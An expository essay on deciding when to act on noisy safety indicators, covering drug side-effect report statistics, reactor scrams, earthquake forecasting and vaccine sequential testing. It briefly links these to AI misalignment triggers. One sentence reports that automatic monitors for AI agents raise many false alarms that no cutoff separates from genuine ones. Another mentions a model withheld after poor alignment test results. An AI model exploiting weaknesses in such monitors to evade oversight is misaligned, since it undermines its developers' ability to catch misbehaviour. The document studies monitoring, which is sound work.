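# Acting on Noisy Safety Signals: Drug Monitoring, Reactor Shutdowns, Earthquake Warnings and AI Misalignment Triggers

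## When to act on an indicator that is often wrong

Some dangers become visible only when it is too late to prevent the harm. People who guard against them watch an indicator, a measured quantity loosely related to the danger, and set a threshold for concern. When the indicator crosses the threshold, it raises a flag. Flags are often wrong, and someone has to decide how to respond to each one before anyone knows whether the danger is real.

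Drug regulators face this problem once a medicine is on sale. They collect reports of suspected side effects and look for harms reported more often for one drug than they would expect from reports about other drugs. Such an excess may reflect a real danger or only a news story that prompted patients to write in.

Nuclear engineers have to decide in advance when to shut a reactor down, because it can become dangerous faster than an operator can respond. They connect instruments to a system that shuts the reactor down automatically (a scram) when a reading passes a set value, and they leave a margin for error because instruments drift. A needless scram interrupts electricity generation, while a scram that fails to happen could destroy the reactor.

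Seismologists cannot say when a large earthquake will strike, but they can often say that one has become more likely. In *Cost–benefit analyses to assess the potential of Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, Douglas and Azarbakht (2020) note that the hazard can rise as much as a thousandfold just before a large earthquake, yet the probability of a damaging one in the coming days or weeks generally stays below 5%. In 2009, Italian officials had to decide what to tell the residents of L'Aquila during a period of raised hazard.

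AI developers now face a similar decision about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers did not intend and would reject. A misalignment trigger would be a rule, fixed in advance, that commits a developer to an action, such as halting a release, when tests for such behaviour reach a set level. The commitments described in Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) and in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* depend instead on what a model can do, such as whether it could help someone build a weapon. But developers also act on signs of misalignment. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, describes how OpenAI dropped the planned October release of a model that had scored poorly on alignment tests.

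### Four outcomes

Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000) argue in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* that yes-or-no decisions of this sort have the same structure in every field, whether the danger is a tumour, a cracked aircraft wing or an approaching storm. The danger is either present or absent, and the person in charge must decide whether to act.

| | Danger present | Danger absent |
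|---|---|---|
| **Action taken** | Hit | False alarm |
| **No action taken** | Miss | Correct all-clear |

Both kinds of error are unavoidable when safe and dangerous cases can produce the same reading. Swets and colleagues illustrate this with glaucoma, an eye disease that usually occurs with high pressure in the eye. In their made-up figures, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes have pressures from 10 to 50. A reading of 5 must come from a healthy eye and a reading of 45 from a diseased one, but a reading of 25 could come from either, so no threshold can separate the two groups without error.

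A test's sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of safe cases that it does not flag. The chance that a flag is right also depends on how common dangerous cases are, so it can be well below 90% even for a test with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

That conclusion is badly wrong if the danger is rare. Suppose the base rate, the share of all cases that are dangerous, is 1%. Among 10,000 cases, 100 are dangerous, and the test flags 90 of them. The other 9,900 are safe, but the test wrongly flags 5% of them, or 495.

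| | Danger present | Danger absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flag** | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| **No flag** | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| **Total** | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags, or about 15%, correspond to a real danger. This share, called the positive predictive value, is the number that matters when deciding how to respond to a flag. False alarms outnumber hits because the test was applied to far more safe cases than dangerous ones.

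With the same test, two thirds of flags are right when the base rate is 10%, but fewer than 2% are right when it is 0.1%. *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes*, a paper on tuberculosis testing, concludes that the number of missed cases and the number of healthy people treated unnecessarily depend on how common the disease is, whatever the test's sensitivity and specificity. So a positive predictive value measured in one population does not carry over to another.

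"False alarm rate" can mean either the share of safe cases that a test flags, which is 5% in the example, or the share of flags that are false, which is 85%. Meteorologists use the phrase both ways. A claim that a system has a low false alarm rate is nearly useless unless the reader knows which share it refers to.

### When acting pays

Whether to act on a flag that is wrong 85% of the time depends on what acting costs. Weather forecasters have had a simple way to work this out since the 1920s. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* explains it for a person who faces an adverse event such as ice on a road.

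Protecting against the event costs an amount C, which the person pays whether or not the event then happens. Failing to protect costs nothing if the event stays away and a larger amount L if it comes. Now take all the occasions on which the probability of the event is p. Acting costs C every time. Not acting costs L on a fraction p of the occasions, so it costs pL on average. Acting is cheaper when C is less than pL, and dividing both sides by L gives the rule:

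act when p > C/L

If an action costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, its cost-loss ratio (C/L) is 0.1, and it is worth taking whenever the danger is more than 10% likely.

If the loss in the 15% flag example were $1 million, ignoring 100 such flags would lead to about 15 losses, or roughly $15 million. Taking a $50,000 precaution every time would cost $5 million, which is plainly better, even though 85 of the 100 precautions would achieve nothing. Taking a $500,000 precaution every time would cost $50 million, so it would be better to accept the losses. The flag is equally reliable in both cases, so two people can agree on how likely the danger is and still sensibly disagree about whether to act, because they have different actions in mind.

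Often more than one action is available, which makes the decision easier. Swets and colleagues point out that one can set two or three thresholds and attach a stronger response to each higher one. A slightly suspicious mammogram might lead to another scan, and a very suspicious one to a biopsy.

Real cost-loss ratios tend to be low. Richardson collects several from studies of weather-sensitive businesses: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners, 0.01 to 0.12 for airlines deciding how much fuel to load, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. People with ratios this low should expect to be wrong most of the times they act. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the arithmetic to Aesop's shepherd boy. Responding to a warning costs $60, because six villagers each lose an hour's work at $10 an hour, while a wolf that takes three sheep at $200 each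 costs the village $600. The boy should therefore have cried wolf whenever he thought a wolf was more than 10% likely. Up to 90% of his warnings could have been false without his having done anything wrong, but the villagers stopped listening after two or three false alarms.

The rule also shows who can benefit from an indicator. In the worked example, a flag raises the probability of danger from 1% to 15%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to about 0.1%. People whose precaution costs less than 0.1% of the loss should always take it, and those whose precaution costs more than 15% should never take it on this evidence, so the indicator helps only people in between. Richardson finds the same pattern in actual rain forecasts made five days ahead. Users with cost-loss ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 got no benefit from a plain yes-or-no forecast, while users with ratios near 0.3 got up to 40%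 of the benefit of a perfect forecast.

### Moving the threshold and improving the evidence

Raising the threshold for an alarm reduces false alarms but increases the number of real cases missed. In *Better Decisions through Science* (2000), by Swets, Dawes and Monahan, a threshold of 20 on the eye-pressure scale catches 90% of people with glaucoma but also flags half of healthy people. A threshold of 35 flags almost no healthy people but misses more than half of those with glaucoma. In their mammography example, lowering the threshold from a 5% to a 2% probability of cancer increases the share of cancers found from 80% to 95%, but also increases the share of healthy women flagged from 20% to 50%.

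A receiver operating characteristic curve plots the share of dangerous cases caught against the share of safe cases flagged, for every possible threshold. Choosing a threshold means choosing a point on that curve. Reducing both misses and false alarms requires a different curve, which takes evidence that better distinguishes dangerous cases from safe ones.

Evidence can be improved without a better instrument. Swets and colleagues describe an experiment in which radiologists at community hospitals read a set of mammograms in their usual way, then read the same images months later with a checklist of features that specialists had drawn up. In the second reading, a statistical formula turned their ratings into a probability of cancer. The radiologists still made the final decision, and they became as accurate as specialists who had used the checklist.

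Sometimes false and genuine alarms have such similar scores that adjusting the threshold helps very little. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* that 39% to 58% of alarms from automatic monitors for AI agents were false, and that no cutoff cleanly separated them from the genuine ones.

A low threshold makes more sense when a danger is common or does great harm if missed, and a high one when the danger is rare or the response is expensive. These considerations can conflict. Missing a crack in an aircraft wing may kill everyone on board, which seems to call for a very low threshold, but Swets and colleagues observe that cracks are so rare that a low threshold would produce an unworkable number of false alarms. The cost-loss rule accounts for this as long as p is the probability that the danger is real *given the flag*, which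 depends on the base rate. Using the test's sensitivity as p instead would ground many sound aircraft.

*A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, a paper about a popular formula for choosing cutoffs in medical tests, shows that any cutoff is the best one for some weighting of misses against false alarms. Anyone who uses a cutoff therefore accepts that weighting, whether or not they had one in mind. This can go wrong when a cutoff is reused for a different purpose, as happened with early HIV tests. According to Swets and colleagues, their cutoffs were meant for screening donated blood, where a false alarm wastes a pint of blood. Laboratories then kept the same cutoffs for diagnosing people, where a false alarm frightens someone who is healthy.

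### Where the rule runs into trouble

The cost-loss rule needs numbers for C and L. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, accept that the loss in a disaster includes human suffering, and say that one has to assume it can "in principle, be given a numerical value". To avoid using money, Richardson suggests asking people what chance of the worst outcome they would run before they preferred to pay for certain protection, and using that probability as the threshold. This replaces the price with a judgement, which will vary from person to person. It also does not help much when one party pays for the precaution and another suffers the loss. Jackson objected to OpenAI's decision on similar grounds. He thought that the company had probably decided correctly, but that a private company should not have been the one deciding.

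Precautions often prevent only part of the loss. Evacuating a town before an earthquake, for example, saves the people but not the buildings. Richardson shows that the rule still holds if L includes only the loss that the action would prevent. If an action prevents half of the loss, the probability must be twice as high to justify it.

Unknown base rates are a bigger problem. The rule assumes that events given a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time, which forecasters can check against thousands of past days. Without such a record, p is partly a guess. In the worked example, a base rate anywhere between 0.1% and 10% would put the positive predictive value anywhere between 2% and 67%, a range wide enough to justify almost any decision. One can still work backwards to find how high the base rate must be for acting on a flag to be worthwhile. With 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity,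 the threshold is roughly 0.6% for an action costing a tenth of the loss. People who disagree about the base rate may still agree on whether it is above 0.6%. Even this requires knowing the sensitivity and specificity, which have to be measured on cases whose true status is already known. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) says that alignment researchers lack base-rate data and a workable list of the ways a system can fail, and that the systems themselves keep changing.

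The best threshold for issuing a warning also depends on whether people will respond. Roulston and Smith modelled a public that heeds warnings less as false alarms become more common. For a cost-loss ratio of 0.01, the best threshold could rise from 1% to about 30%, which cut average costs by more than half. That was the most favourable case, in which the public was only mildly intolerant of false alarms and confident forecasts were common. Where people were very intolerant of false alarms and confident forecasts were rare, adjusting the threshold cut costs by less than 5%, because hardly anyone heeded the warnings anyway.

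Irreversible losses are the hardest case. The rule minimises the average cost over a long run of similar decisions. An orchard owner who loses one crop to frost can still benefit from the policy in other years, but not if the loss ends the run. Richardson lets people who dread a large loss act at probabilities below C/L, but that does not determine how far below. Treating the loss as infinite doesn't work either, because C/L then falls to zero and every precaution against every conceivable danger passes the test, including precautions that contradict one another. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* treats any non-zero rate of catastrophic failure as unacceptable until exhaustive analysis shows otherwise. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead, but it does not settle how much delay or expense a developer should accept because of one doubtful flag.

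## How drug-report databases flag a possible harm

Clinical trials often miss rare side effects because they involve a limited number of people and last a limited time. So once a medicine is on sale, regulators also collect spontaneous reports, which doctors, patients and drug companies send when they suspect a medicine has harmed someone. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026) describes the three largest collections: FAERS in the United States, EudraVigilance in the European Union, and VigiBase, which belongs to the World Health Organization (WHO). VigiBase gained more than 2.7 million reports in 2019, according to *Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances*.

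Nobody can read millions of reports closely, so regulators use statistics to pick out combinations of a drug and an event, such as a particular painkiller and liver failure, that deserve a closer look. A combination that crosses a statistical threshold is only a flag. In drug safety, a signal is information that someone has judged strong enough to justify investigating a possible new link, but many papers call every flag a signal.

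### Why the reports give no rates

A report database can't show how often a drug causes liver failure, because that requires dividing the number of users who suffered it by the total number of users, and the database contains neither number. Suppose one drug has 50 reports of liver failure and ten million users, while another has 5 reports and 100,000 users. The second drug has ten times as many reports per user, but the database lacks the user counts needed to see this.

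The number of reports is also a poor guide to the number of injuries. Hammad, Naylor and colleagues point out in *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (2025) that many injuries never reach the database, while others enter it several times because the patient, the doctor and the manufacturer each send a report. News coverage, lawsuits and regulators' announcements prompt people to file reports. Reports often omit the dose or the patient's other medicines or illnesses.

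### Comparing reports with other reports

The usual way around the missing number of users is to look at shares. Analysts work out what share of a drug's reports mention a particular event, then compare it with the share for all other drugs. If twice as many people start taking the drug, its reports of every kind should roughly double and the share should stay the same. Under-reporting cancels out too, as long as it affects all of the drug's side effects equally. This approach, called disproportionality analysis, needs only four counts. Here they are for an invented database of a million reports:

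| | Event Y | All other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Drug X** | a = 3 | b = 497 | 500 |
| **All other drugs** | c = 997 | d = 998,503 | 999,500 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is one share divided by the other:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

Event Y appears in 0.6% of the reports for drug X and in about 0.1% of the reports for other drugs, so the PRR is 6.0. The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares, dividing the reports that mention the event by those that do not:

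ROR = (a / b) / (c / d) = ad / bc

It also comes to 6.0 here, because the two ratios are nearly equal whenever the event makes up a small part of the reports.

A high ratio may be a coincidence, so analysts add further conditions. *Safety analysis of Oseltamivir and Baloxavir Marboxil after market approval* gives the criteria that the UK regulator uses for the PRR: a ratio of at least 2, a chi-squared value of at least 4, and at least 3 reports. Chi-squared measures how far the four counts are from what one would expect if the drug and the event were unrelated:

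χ² = N(ad − bc)² / [(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)], where N is the total number of reports

If the drug and the reaction were unrelated, a chi-squared value above 4 would come up by chance a little less than 5% of the time. Drug X scores 12.5 and meets all three conditions, although the chi-squared calculation is unreliable with so few reports. For the ROR, analysts usually require the lower end of its 95% confidence interval to be above 1. For Drug X it is 1.9, so the ROR also flags the drug.

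The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns that the association is purely statistical and cannot be interpreted as a cause or a measure of risk, so a PRR of 6 does not mean that drug X makes the event six times as likely. The ratio can also depend on very few reports. If a news story had prompted two of the three reports, the ratio would have been about 2 without the story.

### Shrinking the ratio when reports are few

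The same comparison can be made with an expected count. If drug X and event Y were unrelated, we would expect 500 × 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.5 reports to mention both. There were 3, which again gives a ratio of 6. But with counts this small, one more report would raise the ratio to 8, and one fewer would lower it to 4.

The ratio is even less reliable for rarer combinations. Tan and colleagues give the example of a single report where 0.01 were expected, which produces a ratio of 100. DuMouchel (1999), in *Bayesian data mining in large frequency tables*, searched FDA reports on 1,398 drugs and 952 kinds of event, and most of the more than one million combinations had either one report or none. Ranking them by ratio alone would put many coincidences at the top of the list.

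Statisticians deal with this by shrinkage. They pull each ratio towards 1, the value for no association, and they pull hardest where there are fewest reports. The information component (IC) does it by adding half a report to both the observed count N and the expected count E. Norén, Hopstadius and Bate (2011), in *Shrinkage observed-to-expected ratios for robust and transparent large-scale pattern discovery*, set out the approach. The result is on a logarithmic scale:

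IC = log₂[(N + 0.5) / (E + 0.5)]

An IC of 0 means that reports are as frequent as expected, and each extra point means a doubling. For drug X the IC is log₂(3.5 / 1.0) = 1.8, which corresponds to a ratio of 3.5 instead of 6. With 300 reports against 50 expected, adding a half to each count would have lowered the ratio only from 6 to 5.95.

Analysts raise a flag when the lower end of the IC's 95% interval is above 0. A published approximation, which appears in *A systemic pharmacovigilance assessment of ophthalmic atropine*, puts that lower end at

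IC₀₂₅ = IC − 3.3(N + 0.5)^(−1/2) − 2(N + 0.5)^(−3/2)

For drug X this is 1.81 − 1.76 − 0.31 = −0.26, so there is no flag. The approximation is close to the exact result of −0.24, which is calculated by assuming the true ratio has a gamma distribution (a flexible curve for positive quantities).

So the same three reports raise a flag under the PRR but not under the IC. The lack of a flag doesn't mean the drug is safe, because the interval runs from just under a ratio of 1 to well above it. A fourth report would lift the lower end to about 0.4 on the IC's logarithmic scale and raise the flag. The half-report is also large enough that one or two reports can never raise a flag, however few were expected. This reduces the number of flags caused by coincidence, but analysts will detect some real harms one or two reports later.

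### Letting the database set the amount of shrinkage

Adding half a report is convenient, but the amount is the same for every database. DuMouchel's method, the gamma-Poisson shrinker, uses the data to estimate how much to add. It gives each combination a true ratio λ, and the number of reports varies randomly around λE. It assumes that the λ values for the whole database come from a mixture of two gamma distributions, typically a large group of combinations with ratios near 1 and a small group with higher ones. Five numbers describe the mixture: α₁ and β₁ for one group, α₂ and β₂ for the other, and the share of combinations that belong to the first. The analyst picks the five values that make the observed counts most probable.

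With the mixture in hand, the analyst goes back to each combination and asks how probable each value of λ is, given its reports. The empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM) is the geometric mean of that distribution. openEBGM's *R/f_posteriorCalcs.R*, a piece of free software keyed to the equations in DuMouchel's paper, computes it as

ln EBGM = Q[ψ(α₁ + N) − ln(β₁ + E)] + (1 − Q)[ψ(α₂ + N) − ln(β₂ + E)]

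Here Q is the probability that the combination belongs to the first group, and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large arguments. A combination is usually flagged if EB05, the value that λ has a 95% chance of exceeding, is at least 2.

The software's guide, openEBGM (2023), uses FDA reports on food products and supplements as its example. The fitted mixture has about 7% of combinations in a group whose ratios average 8, and the rest in a group averaging about 1.1. One vitamin product had a single report of a cardiac function test, where 0.0003 were expected, so its crude ratio was 3,356. Under the model, it had a 35% chance of belonging to the high group, which led to an EBGM of 2.63 and an EB05 of only 0.52. Of 17,189 combinations, 131 had an EB05 of 2 or more, a cutoff the guide describes as arbitrary.

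If the same mixture applied to the invented database, drug X would get an EBGM of about 2.8 and an EB05 of about 0.9. The four statistics then divide evenly:

| Statistic | Drug X and event Y | Customary threshold | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRR | 6.0, χ² = 12.5, 3 reports | PRR ≥ 2, χ² ≥ 4, at least 3 reports | Yes |
| ROR | 6.0, lower bound 1.9 | Lower bound above 1 | Yes |
| IC | 1.8, lower bound −0.26 | Lower bound above 0 | No |
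| EBGM | 2.8, EB05 0.9 | EB05 ≥ 2 | No |

Published papers sometimes give the wrong formula for the EBGM. *Safety assessment of laronidase* (Lin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) prints the crude ratio of observed to expected reports, which includes no shrinkage, with a lower bound taken from the ROR. The error hardly matters for the side effects the paper discusses most, which have dozens or hundreds of reports each. But for drug X, the printed formula gives a value of 6 and a lower bound of 2.3, which would raise a flag that the real EBGM does not.

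One criticism of the real method is that estimating the mixture from the data and then applying it to the same data can understate the uncertainty. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes*, raise this objection to several modern methods but regard DuMouchel's work as a model of how to borrow information across cases. Thousands of combinations determine the mixture's five numbers so well that a fuller analysis gives nearly the same answers. Tan and colleagues worry more about the assumption of two groups. A report table contains many zeros for combinations that could never occur, such as a pill and an injection-site reaction, so they recommend checking for an excess of zeros before using the method.

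Some analysts require several statistics to agree. *Safety analysis of Oseltamivir and Baloxavir Marboxil after market approval* counts a combination only if all four statistics flag it. This removes flags like the one for drug X, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds. All four statistics use the same four counts, so a news story that inflates one statistic also inflates the others.

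### The threshold matters more than the statistic

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) and 33 partner organisations studied these methods between 2009 and 2015 in a project called PROTECT. In *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice*, Kurz (2017), who worked at the agency, summarises the project's conclusion that users can choose a statistic mainly for convenience, but should set the threshold according to how early they want to detect harms, how many flags they can expect and how many people are available to examine the flags. Hammad and colleagues describe a comparison that found no statistic was consistently best across the databases of national regulators, international bodies and drug companies. Settings that caught more true side effects often produced a larger share of false flags.

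The PRR and the IC disagree about drug X in the table above, but they would agree if the PRR's minimum were raised from three reports to four. Swapping one statistic for another mostly moves the user to a different point on much the same receiver operating characteristic curve.

Grundmark, Holmberg and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing the noise in signal detection of adverse drug reactions*, measured what a stricter threshold misses. EudraVigilance had recently raised its minimum from three reports to five, because most PRR flags were noise and experts had to dismiss them by hand. For four drugs used against prostate disease and diabetes, the change cut the number of flags by 14% to 36%. It also lost 5% to 20% of the side effects already listed in the drugs' official product information. The largest losses, 33% to 70%, were among the flags that experts could not explain away and that might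 have pointed to something new.

Grundmark and colleagues got better results by changing the comparison. Diabetes drugs attract reports of diabetes complications, so they look suspicious beside drugs for unrelated conditions. Comparing each drug only with others for the same kind of illness removed up to 63% of the false flags caused by the illness itself. For three of the four drugs, it also increased the number of unexplained flags worth examining. Hammad and colleagues describe a similar case, in which early analyses linked SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of diabetes drugs, to sudden kidney injury. The flag disappeared when researchers compared them with suitable alternative treatments, and later studies suggested that the drugs may even protect the kidneys.

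The comparison group can also be too narrow. When Grundmark and colleagues compared metformin, a common diabetes drug, only with its closest chemical relatives, they detected none of its known side effects. A side effect is hard to detect when the comparison drugs cause it too. No version of the method detected every known side effect. Those it missed were often general complaints such as headache and nausea, which so many drugs cause that no single one stands out.

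These studies need a reference set of cases whose true status is already known. Listed side effects can serve as the true cases, but drug safety has no reliable set of false ones, because a combination of a drug and an event that nobody has linked to harm may be an undiscovered problem of the kind the database is meant to find. Grundmark and colleagues therefore did not calculate sensitivity, specificity or positive predictive value, and relied instead on the ratio of false flags to unexplained ones.

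In 2016, PROTECT led the EMA to change the statistics and thresholds in the monitoring reports it produces every month or two for more than 1,500 substances. Kurz reports fewer false positives and more confirmed signals afterwards, though he calls the results preliminary.

### Looking at more than the count

All of these statistics give a careful hospital report and a one-line complaint the same weight. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which searches VigiBase for the WHO, has used a broader score called vigiRank since 2014. Disproportionality raises the score, and so do detailed reports, recent reports, reports with a written account of the case, and reports from several countries. Scores run from 0.011 to 0.34, and a combination with only disproportionality in its favour gets 0.023.

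Caster, Sandberg and colleagues (2017), in *vigiRank for statistical signal detection in pharmacovigilance*, tested the score in the centre's routine work. Staff gave 194 combinations a first assessment, starting with the highest scores. They passed 18 to experts for in-depth study, and 6 of those (3.1% of the 194) became signals that the centre decided to communicate. Between 2009 and 2013, when the centre picked out combinations whose IC lower bound had just risen above 0, it had needed 1,592 first assessments to find 19 signals, or 1.2%.

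That is a real improvement, but its size is uncertain because six signals is a small number and the two periods differed in more than the score. The centre had reorganised its assessments and changed some of its staff. It had also switched from examining everything that crossed a threshold to starting with the best candidates, which would probably have raised the success rate under any sensible ranking. Caster and colleagues acknowledge these differences and ask for independent confirmation.

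The other 98.8% of flags were not necessarily false in the sense of the first section. A flag for a side effect that doctors already know about is correct, but it does not count as a signal because it is not new. The 1.2% figure measures how much work it takes to find a signal, and it does not cover harms that neither method flagged.

### Criticism and the READUS-PV guideline

Anyone can now download report data and run these calculations, and the number of published analyses has grown quickly. Hammad and colleagues argue that many of them cause needless alarm. They cite a review of 100 such studies in which 78% did not clearly define the cases, the reactions or the comparison group, and 32% did not state their threshold for a flag. These gaps leave a lot of room for choice, so an author who picks a statistic after seeing the counts could present drug X as either a possible danger or nothing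 unusual.

Hammad and colleagues' main example is statins, the widely used cholesterol drugs. Early analyses found more reports than expected of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease, among people taking them. An FDA investigation and later studies of patients found no increase in risk. Hammad and colleagues also explain that a drug can be wrongly flagged when the cause was another medicine the patient was taking or the illness the drug was meant to treat. A harmful drug can also go unnoticed when a newer drug attracts so many reports of the same event that the older one no longer stands out.

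READUS-PV, a guideline published in 2024, is meant to improve how analyses of drug reports are written up. Specialists from universities, companies and regulators drew up its checklist through several rounds of structured consultation. Authors who follow it explain how they defined their cases, which reports they used for comparison and how they dealt with bias, so readers can see the choices behind a flag. But the checklist covers how to report an analysis, not how to do one, so a fully compliant paper can still raise a false alarm. Hammad and colleagues call its effect on false positives speculative because nobody has tested it yet.

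They also want journals to hold back papers that rest on disproportionality alone, and regulators to lead a group that sets limits on which findings researchers should make public. All four work for Takeda, a drug company, which has an interest in fewer public alarms about its products. But the statin case shows that the problem is real, because patients who stop taking a useful drug over a false alarm can be harmed.

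Holding back doubtful flags can also delay the response to a real harm, and the length of the delay depends on how quickly regulators and companies act on their own. The FDA describes the case of the Sprint Fidelis lead, a fracture-prone wire that connects an implanted defibrillator to the heart. Traditional methods picked up the problem in January 2007. A later search of the agency's device reports showed that data mining could have flagged it in March 2006, ten months earlier. The analysts already knew which device to look for, so a live search might have gained less time.

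## Testing again and again as vaccine data arrive

Databases of side-effect reports don't record how many people took each drug, but some vaccine programmes do. In 1990, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and four health plans set up the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which links patients' vaccinations to their later diagnoses. Analysts can therefore compare how often an illness follows a vaccine with how often it occurs anyway. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* (Davis, 2013) reports that the network has more than nine million members at any one time.

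Speed matters because a new vaccine can reach many people within months. Davis reports that more than 500,000 American infants received RotaShield, a rotavirus vaccine, before its withdrawal. The vaccine raised the risk of intussusception, a dangerous folding of the bowel, more than twentyfold in about the first two weeks after vaccination. Analysts therefore prefer to test the data every week, but frequent testing produces additional false alarms.

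### Why weekly tests raise extra false alarms

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of flagging a harmless vaccine. If an analyst ran such a test every week for a year, using only that week's data each time, the chance of flagging a harmless vaccine at least once would be 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%.

In practice, each test uses all the data collected so far, so consecutive tests largely repeat one another and the error grows more slowly. Two separate tests would give a false alarm 9.75% of the time (1 − 0.95²), but two tests on accumulating data do so about 8% of the time. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives the figures for longer series:

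| Tests at the 5% level | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

The chance of a false alarm keeps rising towards 100%, so anyone who tests for long enough will eventually flag a harmless vaccine. Pocock proposed using a stricter significance level for each test. With ten tests, a level of 1.06% each time keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%, provided the analyst decides on the number of tests in advance.

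### From Wald's test to MaxSPRT

The statistician Abraham Wald developed a method in the 1940s for data that arrive continuously. His sequential probability ratio test compares two hypotheses each time new data come in. Under the null hypothesis, the vaccine leaves the risk unchanged. Under the alternative, it multiplies the risk by a fixed number r. If background rates lead us to expect μ cases by now and we have seen c, the log-likelihood ratio is

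LLR = c ln r − (r − 1)μ

A positive value means that the alternative explains the count better. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* (Suling and Pigeot, 2012) describes how the analyst compares this value with two limits. The analyst flags the vaccine as risky if the value is above the upper limit, accepts that the risk is unchanged if it is below the lower limit, and otherwise waits for more data. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of a miss, Wald's limits are about 2.9 and −2.3.

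Choosing r is difficult. Davis recalls that the Datalink team got opposite results for a new childhood vaccine when they tested for a 20% increase in risk and for a doubling. Suppose a vaccine raises the risk by 20%, and there have been 240 cases where we expected 200. With r = 1.2 the ratio is 3.8, so the test flags the vaccine. With r = 2 the ratio is −33.6, so the test clears it, because 240 cases are much closer to 200 than to the 400 we would expect if the risk had doubled.

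Martin Kulldorff, a biostatistician on the project, solved this with the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT. Its alternative hypothesis is any increase in risk, and it sets r to whatever value fits the data best, which is c/μ:

LLR = c ln(c/μ) − (c − μ) if c is greater than μ, and 0 otherwise

Choosing r after seeing the data favours the alternative hypothesis, so Wald's limits no longer apply. Instead, before surveillance starts, the analyst fixes a critical value and the length of surveillance, T, measured in expected cases. The critical value is set so that, if the vaccine is harmless, the test statistic has a 5% chance of reaching it at any point during surveillance.

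Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, give exact critical values. For T = 10 it is 3.47. Here is how an invented vaccine might fare:

| Expected cases so far | Observed cases | Chance of at least this many if harmless | LLR | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | 8.0% | 1.30 | No |
| 2.0 | 6 | 1.7% | 2.59 | No |
| 2.5 | 8 | 0.4% | 3.81 | Yes |

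An ordinary 5% test would have flagged the vaccine at six cases. MaxSPRT requires stronger evidence because it adjusts for the analyst testing the data repeatedly.

If the expected count reaches ten without a flag, surveillance ends. This outcome is weak evidence of safety, because the test misses a 50% increase in risk 72% of the time. Extending surveillance to 100 expected cases raises the critical value only to 3.95 and the chance of detecting that increase to 98%. Kulldorff and Silva point out that continuing surveillance costs little once the system exists, whereas every extra patient in a clinical trial costs money. Slow detection is the greater worry, because the public is already using the vaccine.

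MaxSPRT can also signal after a single case. With T = 10, this happens if the case appears when analysts expected only about 0.012 cases. Kulldorff and Silva found that requiring at least three to six cases before a signal is generally better. None of the 5% false-alarm probability is then used up on very small counts, so the critical value can be lower later on. For a vaccine that doubles the risk, with T = 20, requiring six cases instead of one raised the chance of detection from 92% to 95% and slightly shortened the average wait.

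### Dividing up the permitted false alarms

Another way to control repeated testing is to spread the permitted 5% chance of a false alarm across the looks at the data. Statisticians call this permitted chance alpha, and an alpha-spending function sets the total they can use by each look.

*Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* (Silva and Maro, 2026) gives an example with two looks at the data. Analysts compare the 28 days after vaccination with the following 56 days in the same people. If the vaccine is harmless, each case has a one in three chance of falling in the first period. The plan allows a 2.5% chance of a false flag at the first look, when there are four cases. The chance that at least three fall in the first period is 11.1%, which is too high, and the chance that all four do is 1.2%, so a flag requires all four. By the second look there are seven cases, and a flag requires at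 least five in the first period. Under the two rules together, a harmless vaccine has a 4.9% chance of being flagged.

The false-alarm budget can be spread over the tests in different ways. *Online Causal Inference with Application to Near Real-Time Post-Market Vaccine Safety Surveillance* (2021) gives the formulas for two common schedules. The Pocock schedule spends the budget roughly evenly and is the usual choice for safety monitoring. The O'Brien–Fleming schedule, common in trials that test whether a treatment works, saves most of it for the end. Halfway through, the Pocock schedule has spent 3.1 of the 5 percentage points, while the O'Brien–Fleming schedule has spent only 0.6. Early spending suits safety monitoring because a late flag protects fewer people.

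A newer alternative needs no schedule. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) describes a running score, the e-value, that does not tend to grow if the treatment makes no difference. In that case, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone checks it.

### When the expected count is wrong

All these methods control false alarms caused by chance, but they assume that analysts know how many cases to expect. The Datalink team found early on that this assumption can be badly wrong.

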